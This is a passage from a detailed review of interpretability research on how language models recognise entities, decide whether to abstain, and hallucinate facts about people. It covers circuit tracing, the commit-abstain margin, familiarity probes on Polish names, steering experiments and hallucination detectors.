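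When asked for a paper by Karpathy, the model wrongly named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active again, but more weakly, and they inhibited the features that lead the model to abstain. When the researchers substantially turned down these "known" features, the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

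| Name in the question | "Known entity" and "known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Active | Off or weak | Correct sport |
| Michael Batkin | Too weak to override the default | Active | Apology |
| Josh Batson | Known-answer features inactive | Active | Declined to name a paper |
| Andrej Karpathy | Several active, but weaker than for Jordan | Suppressed | A paper by other people |

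Anthropic's explanation for such misfires, that the model has no information about the person beyond the name, doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example. The wrong paper was a sensible guess for a deep learning researcher, so the model had evidently linked his name to a field. It lacked only the fact the user wanted, which makes this look like an associated hallucination.

The features called "known answer" may therefore be misnamed. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. It may only estimate what the model is likely to know from how familiar the entity is. That estimate is nearly always right for a question about Jordan's sport, but much less reliable for a question about an obscure detail of a moderately famous person's life.

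### How complete is the circuit?

Some interventions had unexpected results. For example, activating the "unfamiliar name" features during the Jordan question did not make the model abstain. This may be because the Jordan features were still suppressing the "can't answer" features, and a single extra input couldn't overcome that suppression. Similarly, Galeone and colleagues later found that amplifying a latent for invented entities in Gemma 2 2B didn't increase abstention.

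The interventions also worked only when they were strong relative to the features' activity on the original prompts. The steering experiments on Gemma had the same weakness. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. They describe their examples as selected successes. The evidence for the entity circuit comes from a detailed study of four names, and they did not measure how often the circuit operates across hundreds of questions.

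The stand-in model adds some uncertainty of its own. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the stand-in and in the model it imitates, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. In their validation experiments, they usually tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect, which tends to make a circuit look more reliable than it is.

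Other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. A joint review whose contributors include Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath reports that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. It also notes that each graph traces one prompt and doesn't directly reveal a general rule. This limits the evidence for the claim about defaults, which is meant to cover any name in any conversation.

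*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small test posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reused the Batkin example. Adding features specific to Michael Jordan at twice their normal strength raised the model's probability for basketball as Batkin's sport from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. Because those features carried information about Jordan, the test mainly shows that one person's associations can be attached to another's name. The post interprets the result as hallucination caused by entity recognition, but the test doesn't show that recognition suppresses abstention.

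### Measuring the choice before the first word

Earlier probe studies had found that models carry information about whether a question is answerable, yet models often answer unanswerable questions anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to find the parts of the model responsible for this.

They measured the choice just before the model produces its first token. At that point each token in the vocabulary has a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question $x$ is then

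$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the highest logit among the answering tokens and $z_{a^*}$ the highest among the abstaining ones. A margin of zero or more means that the model favours an answer, and a negative margin means that it favours abstaining.

In the main example, Qwen 3.5 4B answered a question that has no definitive answer, with a margin of +3.25. This means the logit of the leading answering token was 3.25 higher than that of the leading abstaining token. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so the answering token was about $e^{3.25} \approx 26$ times as probable. Components in the late layers lowered the margin, but they would have had to lower it by more than another 3.25 to make the model abstain.

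Although the margin is measured at a single token, its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then retracted it.

The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used three benchmarks, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions:

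- KUQ asks about things that nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 gives the model a passage and asks a plausible question that the passage doesn't answer.
- MuSiQue asks questions that require several documents, and removes one of them.

Not knowing a person is only one of many reasons a model may be unable to answer, and none of these benchmarks focuses on it.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and benchmarks. Still, the models favoured an answer on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and describe it as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

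That description goes somewhat beyond the evidence. An AUROC of 0.811 means that unanswerable questions tend to have lower margins, but the model may not have had a usable warning on every question it wrongly answered.

Some replies to questions labeled "unanswerable" also count as failures, though few people would call them hallucinations. In one example, Ministral 3B was given a passage saying that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in a Scottish election, and was asked whose key figures returned to parliament. It replied that Labour's did not return. The reply is true to the passage, but the study counts it as a failure because the question has a false premise.

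### Early commitment and late correction

Because each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the margin splits into a sum of contributions. Nguyen and colleagues give the full breakdown for a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said yes. These are the 20 largest contributions from the components that the study identified as important, with the smaller ones combined:

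| Component | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| MLP in layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Nine other components favouring an answer | +4.35 |
| MLP in layer 21 | −2.29 |
| MLP in layer 27, the last layer | −2.73 |
| Eight other components favouring abstention | −3.07 |
| Total | +4.53 |

The rest of the model added another 3.41, for a final margin of +7.94. A single MLP therefore accounted for most of the change in the margin, and the two largest corrections came after it.

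To find the important components, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each candidate that could scale its output from zero to full strength. They first tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then tuned them twice more, once under pressure to open every gate and once under pressure to close every gate. The gates of components that made no difference followed the pressure. The researchers classed a component as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

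The selected components, which Nguyen and colleagues call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. On their own, these components reproduced the sign of the full margin 88% of the time.

The margin usually rose in favour of answering through roughly the first 80% of the model's depth, whether or not the model abstained. It then fell sharply below zero when the model correctly abstained, but when the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the depth and then fell too little for the model to abstain. In every model, components that promoted answering also tended to come earlier than those that promoted abstention, though the difference was sometimes small. By 80% of the depth, they outnumbered the components that promoted abstention by 3.4 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B but by only 1.1 to 1 in the two Gemma models.

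This timing needs some care to interpret, because the breakdown counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores. It leaves out any effect an early component has by changing a later one. A model could therefore represent a name as unfamiliar in its middle layers, even if the breakdown shows no push towards abstention until near the end.

The names of the two groups are also a little misleading, because the gating method classifies components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by which way they push overall. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models abstain less, although the name suggests they would abstain more. It flipped 31.7% of all test questions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, lowering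 AUROC by 0.17 on average. Many of these components seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart.

By contrast, removing the abstention-promoting components flipped more questions towards answering (17.1%) than towards abstaining (7.8%) but barely changed AUROC. These components seem to lower the margin on most questions without singling out the unanswerable ones. Consistent with this, amplifying them up to threefold made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also decline more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). A stronger late correction would therefore make these models abstain more often without making them better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

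### A small policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide when a model should abstain, leaving the model unchanged. The network took as input the separate contributions of the circuit's components, which the margin adds into one number. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, the share of questions with the right choice between answering and abstaining rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components reached only 69.4%, so the gain depended on which components were used.

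Most of the improvement came from answering more of the questions that have answers, as wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so the accuracy figures imply that the share of those still getting an answer fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The gain in reliability is useful, but the reduction in hallucination is small. The result also weakens the idea that the models already had a signal that a question was unanswerable, because a network trained to find that signal in the circuit still missed about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

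The gain was 21.6 points on KUQ and 7 to 8 points on the other two benchmarks. KUQ is the only one of the three without supporting text, so it is the closest to asking a model about a person from memory. However, a classifier might also learn to recognize the style of KUQ's questions about the future or unsolved science. On two benchmarks absent from its training data, the policy gained an average of 6.9 points. HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full activations, averaged 79.2% on the main benchmarks, about two points behind the policy. Knowing the circuit therefore helped only a little compared with training a good detector without it.

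### Two explanations for an invented answer

In Anthropic's account, the model abstains by default unless recognition overrides it, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' account, the model builds towards an answer and abstention arrives as a correction that is often too weak. These accounts describe different things and don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's default describes how features are connected. Features present in any conversation activate the "can't answer" features, but those don't have to act early. The Batkin graph also contained a push towards naming a sport, which a separate push towards apologising overcame, as a successful correction would.

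The accounts differ more on what goes wrong. Recognizing Karpathy's name weakened the abstention signal, whereas in the question about multiple sclerosis the signal was present but outweighed. Both can happen, perhaps even in the same model. A monitor looking for signs of abstention could detect an outweighed signal, but it may find very little when familiarity suppresses the signal and the model invents something about a famous person. Karpathy's case may fall in between, because the "known answer" features were weaker for him than for Jordan.

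The Karpathy question also falls outside the Commit-Abstain study. Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to unanswerable questions, and Karpathy has written papers, so a correct answer existed. Damaging questions about people, such as whether a named mayor has been convicted of bribery, often have a definite answer too, which the model may get wrong. The override account is therefore more relevant to false claims about familiar people, though it rests on far fewer examples. For strangers, the late-correction account may explain why a model supplies a biography despite some internal sign that it shouldn't, but testing this would require repeating the study with unfamiliar names.

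Work on newer models partly supports the idea of two stages. In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka found that the familiarity signal in the middle layers barely predicted which questions about unfamiliar athletes the model would decline, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Activity in the late layers predicted which ones it would decline with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Familiarity and the decision to abstain therefore seem to be separate, with the decision appearing later.

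*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found the same gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable while they worked on it, but often gave a final answer anyway. Their confidence in "I don't know" was often too low for them to choose that response. Extra reasoning may give a model more chances to notice a problem, but it doesn't ensure that the model abstains.

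It is also unclear how much of this mechanism is specific to unknown entities. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three causes of abstention in Qwen3-4B: ambiguous questions, fictional entities and harmful requests. They built pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about "Starlight Reverie", a novel that doesn't exist. For each cause, they took the average difference in activations between the two versions as a direction.

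Adding the fictional-entity direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less, while random directions had no effect. The results were nearly the same with the model's reasoning mode on or off. But each direction also affected abstention for the other two causes, which suggests that all three share a component. That makes it more plausible that findings from Nguyen and colleagues' mixed questions carry over to unfamiliar people. It also means that researchers can't tell from an internal push towards abstaining alone whether the model failed to recognise a name, found the question ambiguous or classed the request as harmful.

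## Probe studies of familiarity across famous and obscure entities

Researchers can test recognition more directly by training a probe on the model's activity at the name itself, or at the end of the question before the model has written anything. But a probe learns whatever best separates its two groups of training examples. If those groups are famous people and fabricated names, it could be responding to whether the people exist, how famous they are, whether the model has stored facts about them, or just how natural their names look. The difference matters for private citizens, who exist and have ordinary-looking names but aren't famous, and probably have no facts stored about them in the model.

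### Estimating how much a model knows

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained probes to predict how well a model would answer questions about an entity. They gave six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They then took the vectors at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model and averaged them into one vector $z$. The probe turns $z$ into a score:

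$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The training target was the share of questions about the entity that the model answered correctly. For George Washington, for example, Pythia 12B's share was 0.67.

On entities left out of their training data, the probes' scores had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' accuracy. Probes trained on model-written biographies did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 between their scores and the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page was a much weaker predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.32, so the probes seem to measure more than fame. However, raw page views are extremely uneven, which somewhat exaggerates the probes' advantage. The logarithm of page views predicted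 the accuracy of one model's biographies about as well as the probe did (0.65 against 0.66).

The scores reflect the information a model has available at the name, which may be more than it uses in its answers. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on articles about one entity, it often got worse at answering questions about others. They selected 85 entities for which accuracy had fallen, from 50% to 24% on average, while the probe's score had barely changed. Copying the vectors for these names past the later layers brought accuracy almost back to its original level, so the fine-tuned model still had the information but was failing to use it.

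The probe gives one score per entity. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might predict that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name his military academy. This limits the probe's usefulness to someone falsely accused of a crime, because the dispute is over one particular claim.

### Familiar names with wrong answers

The Bielik study by Brzezinka measured familiarity and accuracy on the same entities. It covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated names in each group. Alongside a probe, it used a measure that needs no training, based on how widely activity spreads across the neurons of an MLP layer. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, its share of the total and the resulting measure, called the inverse participation ratio, are

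$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If one neuron accounts for all the activity, the ratio is 1. If four neurons are equally active, it is $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.25$. The idea was that recalling a known entity would concentrate activity in a few neurons, while making something up would spread it across more of them.

This ratio and a closely related entropy measure produced the near-perfect separation of famous names from fabricated and obscure ones. Brzezinka also checked how much of this separation could come from picking the best layer after seeing the results. With randomly shuffled labels, the best layer still reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 in the top 5% of trials, so a useful score for a sample this small has to be well above 0.7.

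Familiarity was easy to detect even in the smallest model, but how accurately the models answered depended heavily on their size. Each model gave five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes, and another model graded the answers.

| Bielik model | Athletes with five correct answers, strict grading | Athletes with five correct answers, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
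| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

The strict grades are somewhat too harsh because they also penalised answers that reached the length limit. Even so, the smallest model answered reliably about very few of the famous athletes, although its activity separated them from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

Within the famous group, the probe's AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the pass mark, with no consistent pattern. Gottesman and Geva did find that probes predicted accuracy, but they trained the probes directly on accuracy and used thousands of entities, from well known to barely known. Much of their correlation may come from that range, whereas Brzezinka was trying to rank 42 people who were all familiar.

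The study also tested two Gemma-4 models on the same Polish names. The dispersion measures worked about as well for cities and writers as they did in Bielik, but their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. The signal therefore depends on what a particular model has learned, which may include little about a person who is well known locally.

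### Ten levels of popularity

Comparing famous names with fabricated ones is an easy test. For a follow-up study, also from July 2026, Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish entities, 300 from each of the same four groups, and sorted them into ten equal bands by Polish Wikipedia page views over twelve months. The dataset also has 240 fabricated names, matched so closely to the real ones in length that token count identified them no better than chance.

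The follow-up covered twelve models from four families. Bielik is a Polish family, and PLLuM consists of models such as Llama 3.1 that were trained further on Polish text. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual, with no special focus on Polish. Each model was asked a question in Polish of the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", and the probe used the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began.

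The most detailed tests used the largest model from each family, with 240 real and 80 fabricated entities that were not in the probe's training data. Each model gave five answers about every entity.

| Model | AUROC, real against fabricated | Correlation of score with popularity | Correct answers in the most popular band | Abstentions in 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.57 | 68% | 0 |
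| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.28 | 43% | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.09 | 25%, not counting abstentions | 779 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.11 | 16% | 0 |

The correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if the probe ranked the real entities in the same order as their page views. Across all twelve models, it was 0.35 to 0.57 for Bielik, 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM, and never above 0.11 for Gemma-4 or Qwen3. Size alone made little difference. The correlation rose only from 0.08 in the 1.7B version of Qwen3 to 0.11 in the 14B version.

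The best evidence that exposure shapes the signal comes from comparing PLLuM models with the models they were built from. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one case and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other, with the architecture and size unchanged. The measurement is somewhat circular, because the probe was trained on the three most popular bands and the fabricated names, which favoured a score that rises with fame. But Brzezinka trained the probes for every model the same way, so the circularity can't explain why the families differ.

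Popularity also predicts whether a model can answer correctly. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular. For Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score still helped to predict wrong answers after accounting for page views and type of entity, so it is probably not just a measure of popularity. Brzezinka also reports that, for Bielik, the probe's score is a better basis for withholding answers than page views alone. However, the figures given are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, which would favour page views because lower is better on this measure.

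Even entities in the lowest popularity band differ greatly from a private citizen, because every real entity in the dataset has a Wikipedia article, though some in that band had no page views in a year. The fabricated names may be a closer comparison for someone with no public profile. Brzezinka screened them against public sources, but this can't rule out that a real person has the same name.

### How much is in the spelling?

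Invented names may look slightly wrong even when they follow the rules of Polish. To measure this, Brzezinka trained simple classifiers on the names alone, without any language model. The best classifier used short sequences of letters and separated real from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probes.

Brzezinka treats 0.786 as the most that natural-looking spelling could explain, but that limit seems too low. A simple classifier trained on this dataset has seen at most 1,440 names, while a language model has seen vastly more Polish text and may be much better at judging which names look natural. Some of the probes' advantage over the classifier could therefore still come from spelling.

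The results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 make it more plausible that the probes detect natural spelling. They separated real from fabricated entities fairly well, yet gave obscure real entities about the same scores as famous ones. A signal of exposure should put obscure entities between famous and fabricated ones, whereas a signal of natural spelling would produce the similar scores seen here. Spelling probably doesn't fully explain the Qwen3 result, because its probe also predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.914, but that figure rests on only seven entities that the model usually answered correctly.

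In the earlier Bielik study, Brzezinka compared obscure real athletes with fabricated ones. If the signal measured only familiarity, it should have barely differed between the two groups, since the models had almost no information about either. But the dispersion measures separated them with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, and the probe with 0.82 to 0.91. This could mean that the models had picked up traces of the obscure athletes, or that the fabricated names still looked unnatural, so it isn't good evidence that the models represent whether a person exists.

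The comparison between famous and obscure real athletes is the strongest argument against a purely spelling-based explanation, because both groups have real names and were almost perfectly separated. Galeone and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, where a single attention head separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993. They also found a surface cue that is present before the first layer, as the length of the name token's input vector alone was enough to classify entities as real or fake with 83% accuracy.

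Methods that rely on the model's output uncertainty can also fail on invented entities with realistic names. *Contrastive Projection* compared the real Mount Cook with the invented Mount Silverhorn. The model predicted a specific height for each with nearly the same confidence (entropy was 2.14 for Mount Cook and 2.36 for Mount Silverhorn).

It is also unclear how far the Polish results extend to other languages. When Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the name unchanged, probes trained in one language kept 96–101% of their performance in the other. On entities missing from their training data, the Bielik probes kept 98–100%, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74–93%. The signal therefore depends little on the language of the question, at least in Bielik. But all the names were Polish, and both studies are by the same author, so the findings on popularity need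 repeating with names from other countries.

### Which models act on the signal

Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four largest models to abstain. It abstained in 58% of its answers about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. The cities also ranged from famous to obscure, so this gap suggests Google trained the model to be careful about biographies in particular. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B had signals that separated real from fabricated names about as well as Gemma's or better, but these models always answered.

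The instruction to reply in one sentence may discourage models from admitting ignorance, but it can't be the full explanation, because Gemma-4-12B received the same instruction and still often abstained. In the earlier study's test of athletes, it abstained on all five attempts for 7 of the 42 famous names, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the fabricated ones. It was at least as likely to abstain on an obscure real athlete as on a fabricated one, although it answered at least once for the other 14 obscure athletes.

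To test whether familiarity affects this behaviour, Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B at layer 30 of 48. The direction $d$ was the average activity for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and fabricated ones, scaled to length 1. At every token, the experiment replaced the model's vector $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha \,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\, d$$

where 3,840 is the number of entries in $h$. At $\alpha = -24$, the added vector is about $24/62 \approx 39\%$ as long as $h$, and at $\alpha = 8$ it is about 13% as long. That is far gentler than the steering in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments on known and unknown latents, which added vectors about twice as long as the original.

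Steering along this direction at $\alpha = -24$ still raised abstention on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. At $\alpha = 8$, abstention on obscure and fabricated athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. The share of unfamiliar names for which it gave a coherent answer rose from 27% to 100%. Random directions of the same length never produced an abstention and made much or all of the output incoherent.

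These results show that Gemma-4-12B is very sensitive to this direction, but not that it normally uses familiarity to decide whether to answer. The steering continued while the model wrote its reply, and the test used the same athletes that had defined the direction. The direction also combines several differences, including popularity and whether the names were fabricated. In Che and Li's work on Gemma 2, steering had a much larger effect than normal variation in the signal, which is a reason for caution here.

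The method also doesn't work on every model. Galeone and colleagues built a direction for Gemma 2 2B the same way, from the average difference between real and fake entities. The direction separated the two groups perfectly, but steering with it made the model abstain less and fabricate more.

Brzezinka found a second direction at layer 44 by comparing unfamiliar names on which Gemma-4-12B abstained with those on which it answered. Pushing the model away from abstention along this direction cut its abstention rate on unfamiliar names from 73% to 36%, but pushing it towards abstention had no effect on famous names. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the first (cosine −0.14), which fits the earlier evidence that recognising a name and deciding to abstain are partly separate steps.

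### Predicting wrong answers

A familiarity probe can run before the model answers, but some other methods, such as semantic entropy, examine the answer itself. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they are spread across the groups. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while five with different meanings give the maximum. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing.

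Brzezinka compared the probe with semantic entropy and with three detectors that read the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The probe was the best at telling real entities from fabricated ones on all four models. Semantic entropy was more consistent at predicting wrong answers about real entities:

| Model | Probe, AUROC for wrong answers | Semantic entropy, AUROC for wrong answers |
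|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The study also tested each method as a way to decide which answers to withhold. It started with only the answer that a method ranked as most reliable, added the others one at a time, and averaged the error rate across all the steps. Semantic entropy scored 0.708, the three other detectors scored 0.737 to 0.773, and the probe scored 0.797, where lower is better. On average, the methods that used the answer predicted errors better than the probe did.

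Most of that advantage comes from how the study graded Gemma-4. The grader marked about 88% of its abstentions as correct, although an abstention contains no fact to check. This made Gemma-4 appear wrong about 60% of the entities, when it was wrong about 90% of those it answered. The probe flagged unfamiliar names as risky, as intended, but Gemma-4 abstained on many of them and the grader counted those abstentions as correct answers, so the probe scored below chance on that model.

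Without Gemma-4, the published figures average 0.825 for the probe, 0.817 for semantic entropy and 0.86 to 0.90 for the other detectors. The probe roughly ties with semantic entropy, the best method, and beats the rest. However, Brzezinka had to adapt the three detectors to one-sentence answers, so the original versions might do better.

The probe also takes much less compute, because it needs only one pass through the question. Semantic entropy in this study needed five complete answers and a second model to group them. But neither method makes these models reliable on such obscure material, because without filtering, the three models that never abstained were wrong about 84–98% of the entities.

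### Famous fictional characters and obscure real people

Comparing famous fictional characters with obscure real people would be the clearest way to separate "real" from "familiar". A probe for familiarity should score Sherlock Holmes above a lower-league footballer, and a probe for existence should do the opposite. No published study appears to have made this comparison, though two come close.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares familiar fictional statements with unfamiliar invented ones in 21 models. For example, one fictional statement places the city of Bikini Bottom, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, in the Pacific Ocean, while an invented one places "Norminsk" in "Jamoates". Neither is true of the real world, but a model has probably read about only Bikini Bottom.

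The researchers put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt, such as unfamiliar inventions or familiar fiction, and then asked about true statements that the model had previously accepted. For facts about cities, the typical model stopped accepting 51–53% of these true statements after reading unfamiliar inventions, but only 17–27% after reading familiar fiction. Familiarity therefore affects how a model handles claims even when none of the claims is true.

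Dies and colleagues also used the models' word probabilities to estimate how familiar each kind of statement was. By this estimate, false statements about real things were, on average, more familiar than statements that are true within a fictional story. This is further evidence that familiarity doesn't correspond to truth, but the study covered cities, medicines and word definitions, not people. It also measured how stable the models' judgements were and did not train a probe for familiarity.

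Nutter and colleagues come closer to testing existence. Their list has 50 real entities, 49 fictional ones and 47 made-up ones, with people in each group. When Llama 3.3 70B completed sentences about whether an entity was real, it gave "real" an average probability of 92% for the real entities, 8% for the fictional ones and 21% for the made-up ones. Familiarity alone would have produced a higher probability for the famous fictional characters than for the unknown made-up names, so the model must also have stored the fact that these characters are fictional.

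All ten real people on the list are famous, from Ada Lovelace to Yuri Gagarin, so obscure people remain untested. The researchers also dropped eight of fifteen question wordings that didn't separate the groups well enough, and five entities that Llama misjudged. Those choices make sense for detecting damage from fine-tuning, but they make the models look better at judging existence than they would on an unselected list. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reused the sentence-completion test with 24 real and 24 fictional entities, and it did not probe for familiarity either.

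Nutter and colleagues' truth probe separated real entities from a combined group of fictional and made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.84 in both Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. In fine-tuned versions of the models, it was worse at distinguishing real entities from famous fictional ones than from made-up names. Part of the reason may be the four statements it scored for each entity. One said that the entity "exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend", which is true of both Harry Potter and Princess Diana. Another said that it exists in neither reality nor fiction, which is false of both. Even a perfect truth probe would therefore score Harry Potter and Princess Diana the same on these two statements.

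As a check, the researchers also let the models reply freely and had another model sort the replies. In the replies included in the main analysis, Qwen3-14B treated real entities as real 99.7% of the time, and fictional and made-up ones as real about 1% of the time. But that analysis left out replies classed as "unknown", such as one saying that something was "not a widely recognized entity", which a model might well say about a private citizen.

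## False claims about people the model does recognise

A model can recognise a person, recall real associations and still get the answer wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. Cheang and colleagues, who made the most detailed study of such errors (published October 2025, revised 2026), conclude that a model's internal activity mostly reflects whether the model is recalling something, and is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

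### Sorting false answers by how much they depend on the name

The researchers took facts about people from Wikidata and had the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences. The models had to fill in a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, because these questions have one answer that is easy to check. The paper's two main examples, Barack Obama and the unknown Brenda Johnston, are therefore not part of the data.

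The paper contrasts the false statement that Obama was born in Chicago with a supposedly true one, that he studied there. But Obama taught law in Chicago and went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. This error illustrates the problem well, because Obama does have a connection to Chicago and the paper gets only the type of connection wrong.

To sort the false answers, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the name to all later tokens, so that the model had to continue the sentence without information about the person. They then compared its next-word probabilities before blocking, $P$, and after, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

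$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the name changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.53. If it changes them from 50% each to 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.007.

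A false answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise.

| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this rule, 16% of Llama's false answers were associated hallucinations. The threshold is strict because it is the average for correct answers, many of which must fall below it. Some of the unassociated answers may therefore depend on the name about as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

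The mix of answers changed with a person's fame, which the researchers measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 5% were correct and 1% were associated hallucinations. For the most popular, the figures were 34%, 52% and 14%. Associated hallucinations are thus mainly a problem for well-known people, but even for them, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common.

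### Detectors that work on guesses but not on false recall

Cheang and colleagues trained detectors to separate correct answers from false ones, using 1,000 of each, and tested them on 200 of each. They did this separately for the two kinds of hallucination. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| What the detector used | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
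| Attention from the answer position to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activity at the answer position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's results were similar, at 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.46 to 0.63 for associated ones. At an intermediate threshold, Llama's answer-position detector caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

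A detector that measured how well five answers to the same question agreed had an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations but only 0.62 for associated ones. A false answer that comes from a strong association tends to be the same each time, so consistency is weak evidence that an answer is true.

If a detector removed all of Llama's unassociated hallucinations and nothing else, 4,912 answers would remain, and 29% of them would still be false.

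Training the model to abstain had much the same limits. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers to others. It then abstained on 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. It abstained on 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to withhold an associated falsehood than a correct answer.

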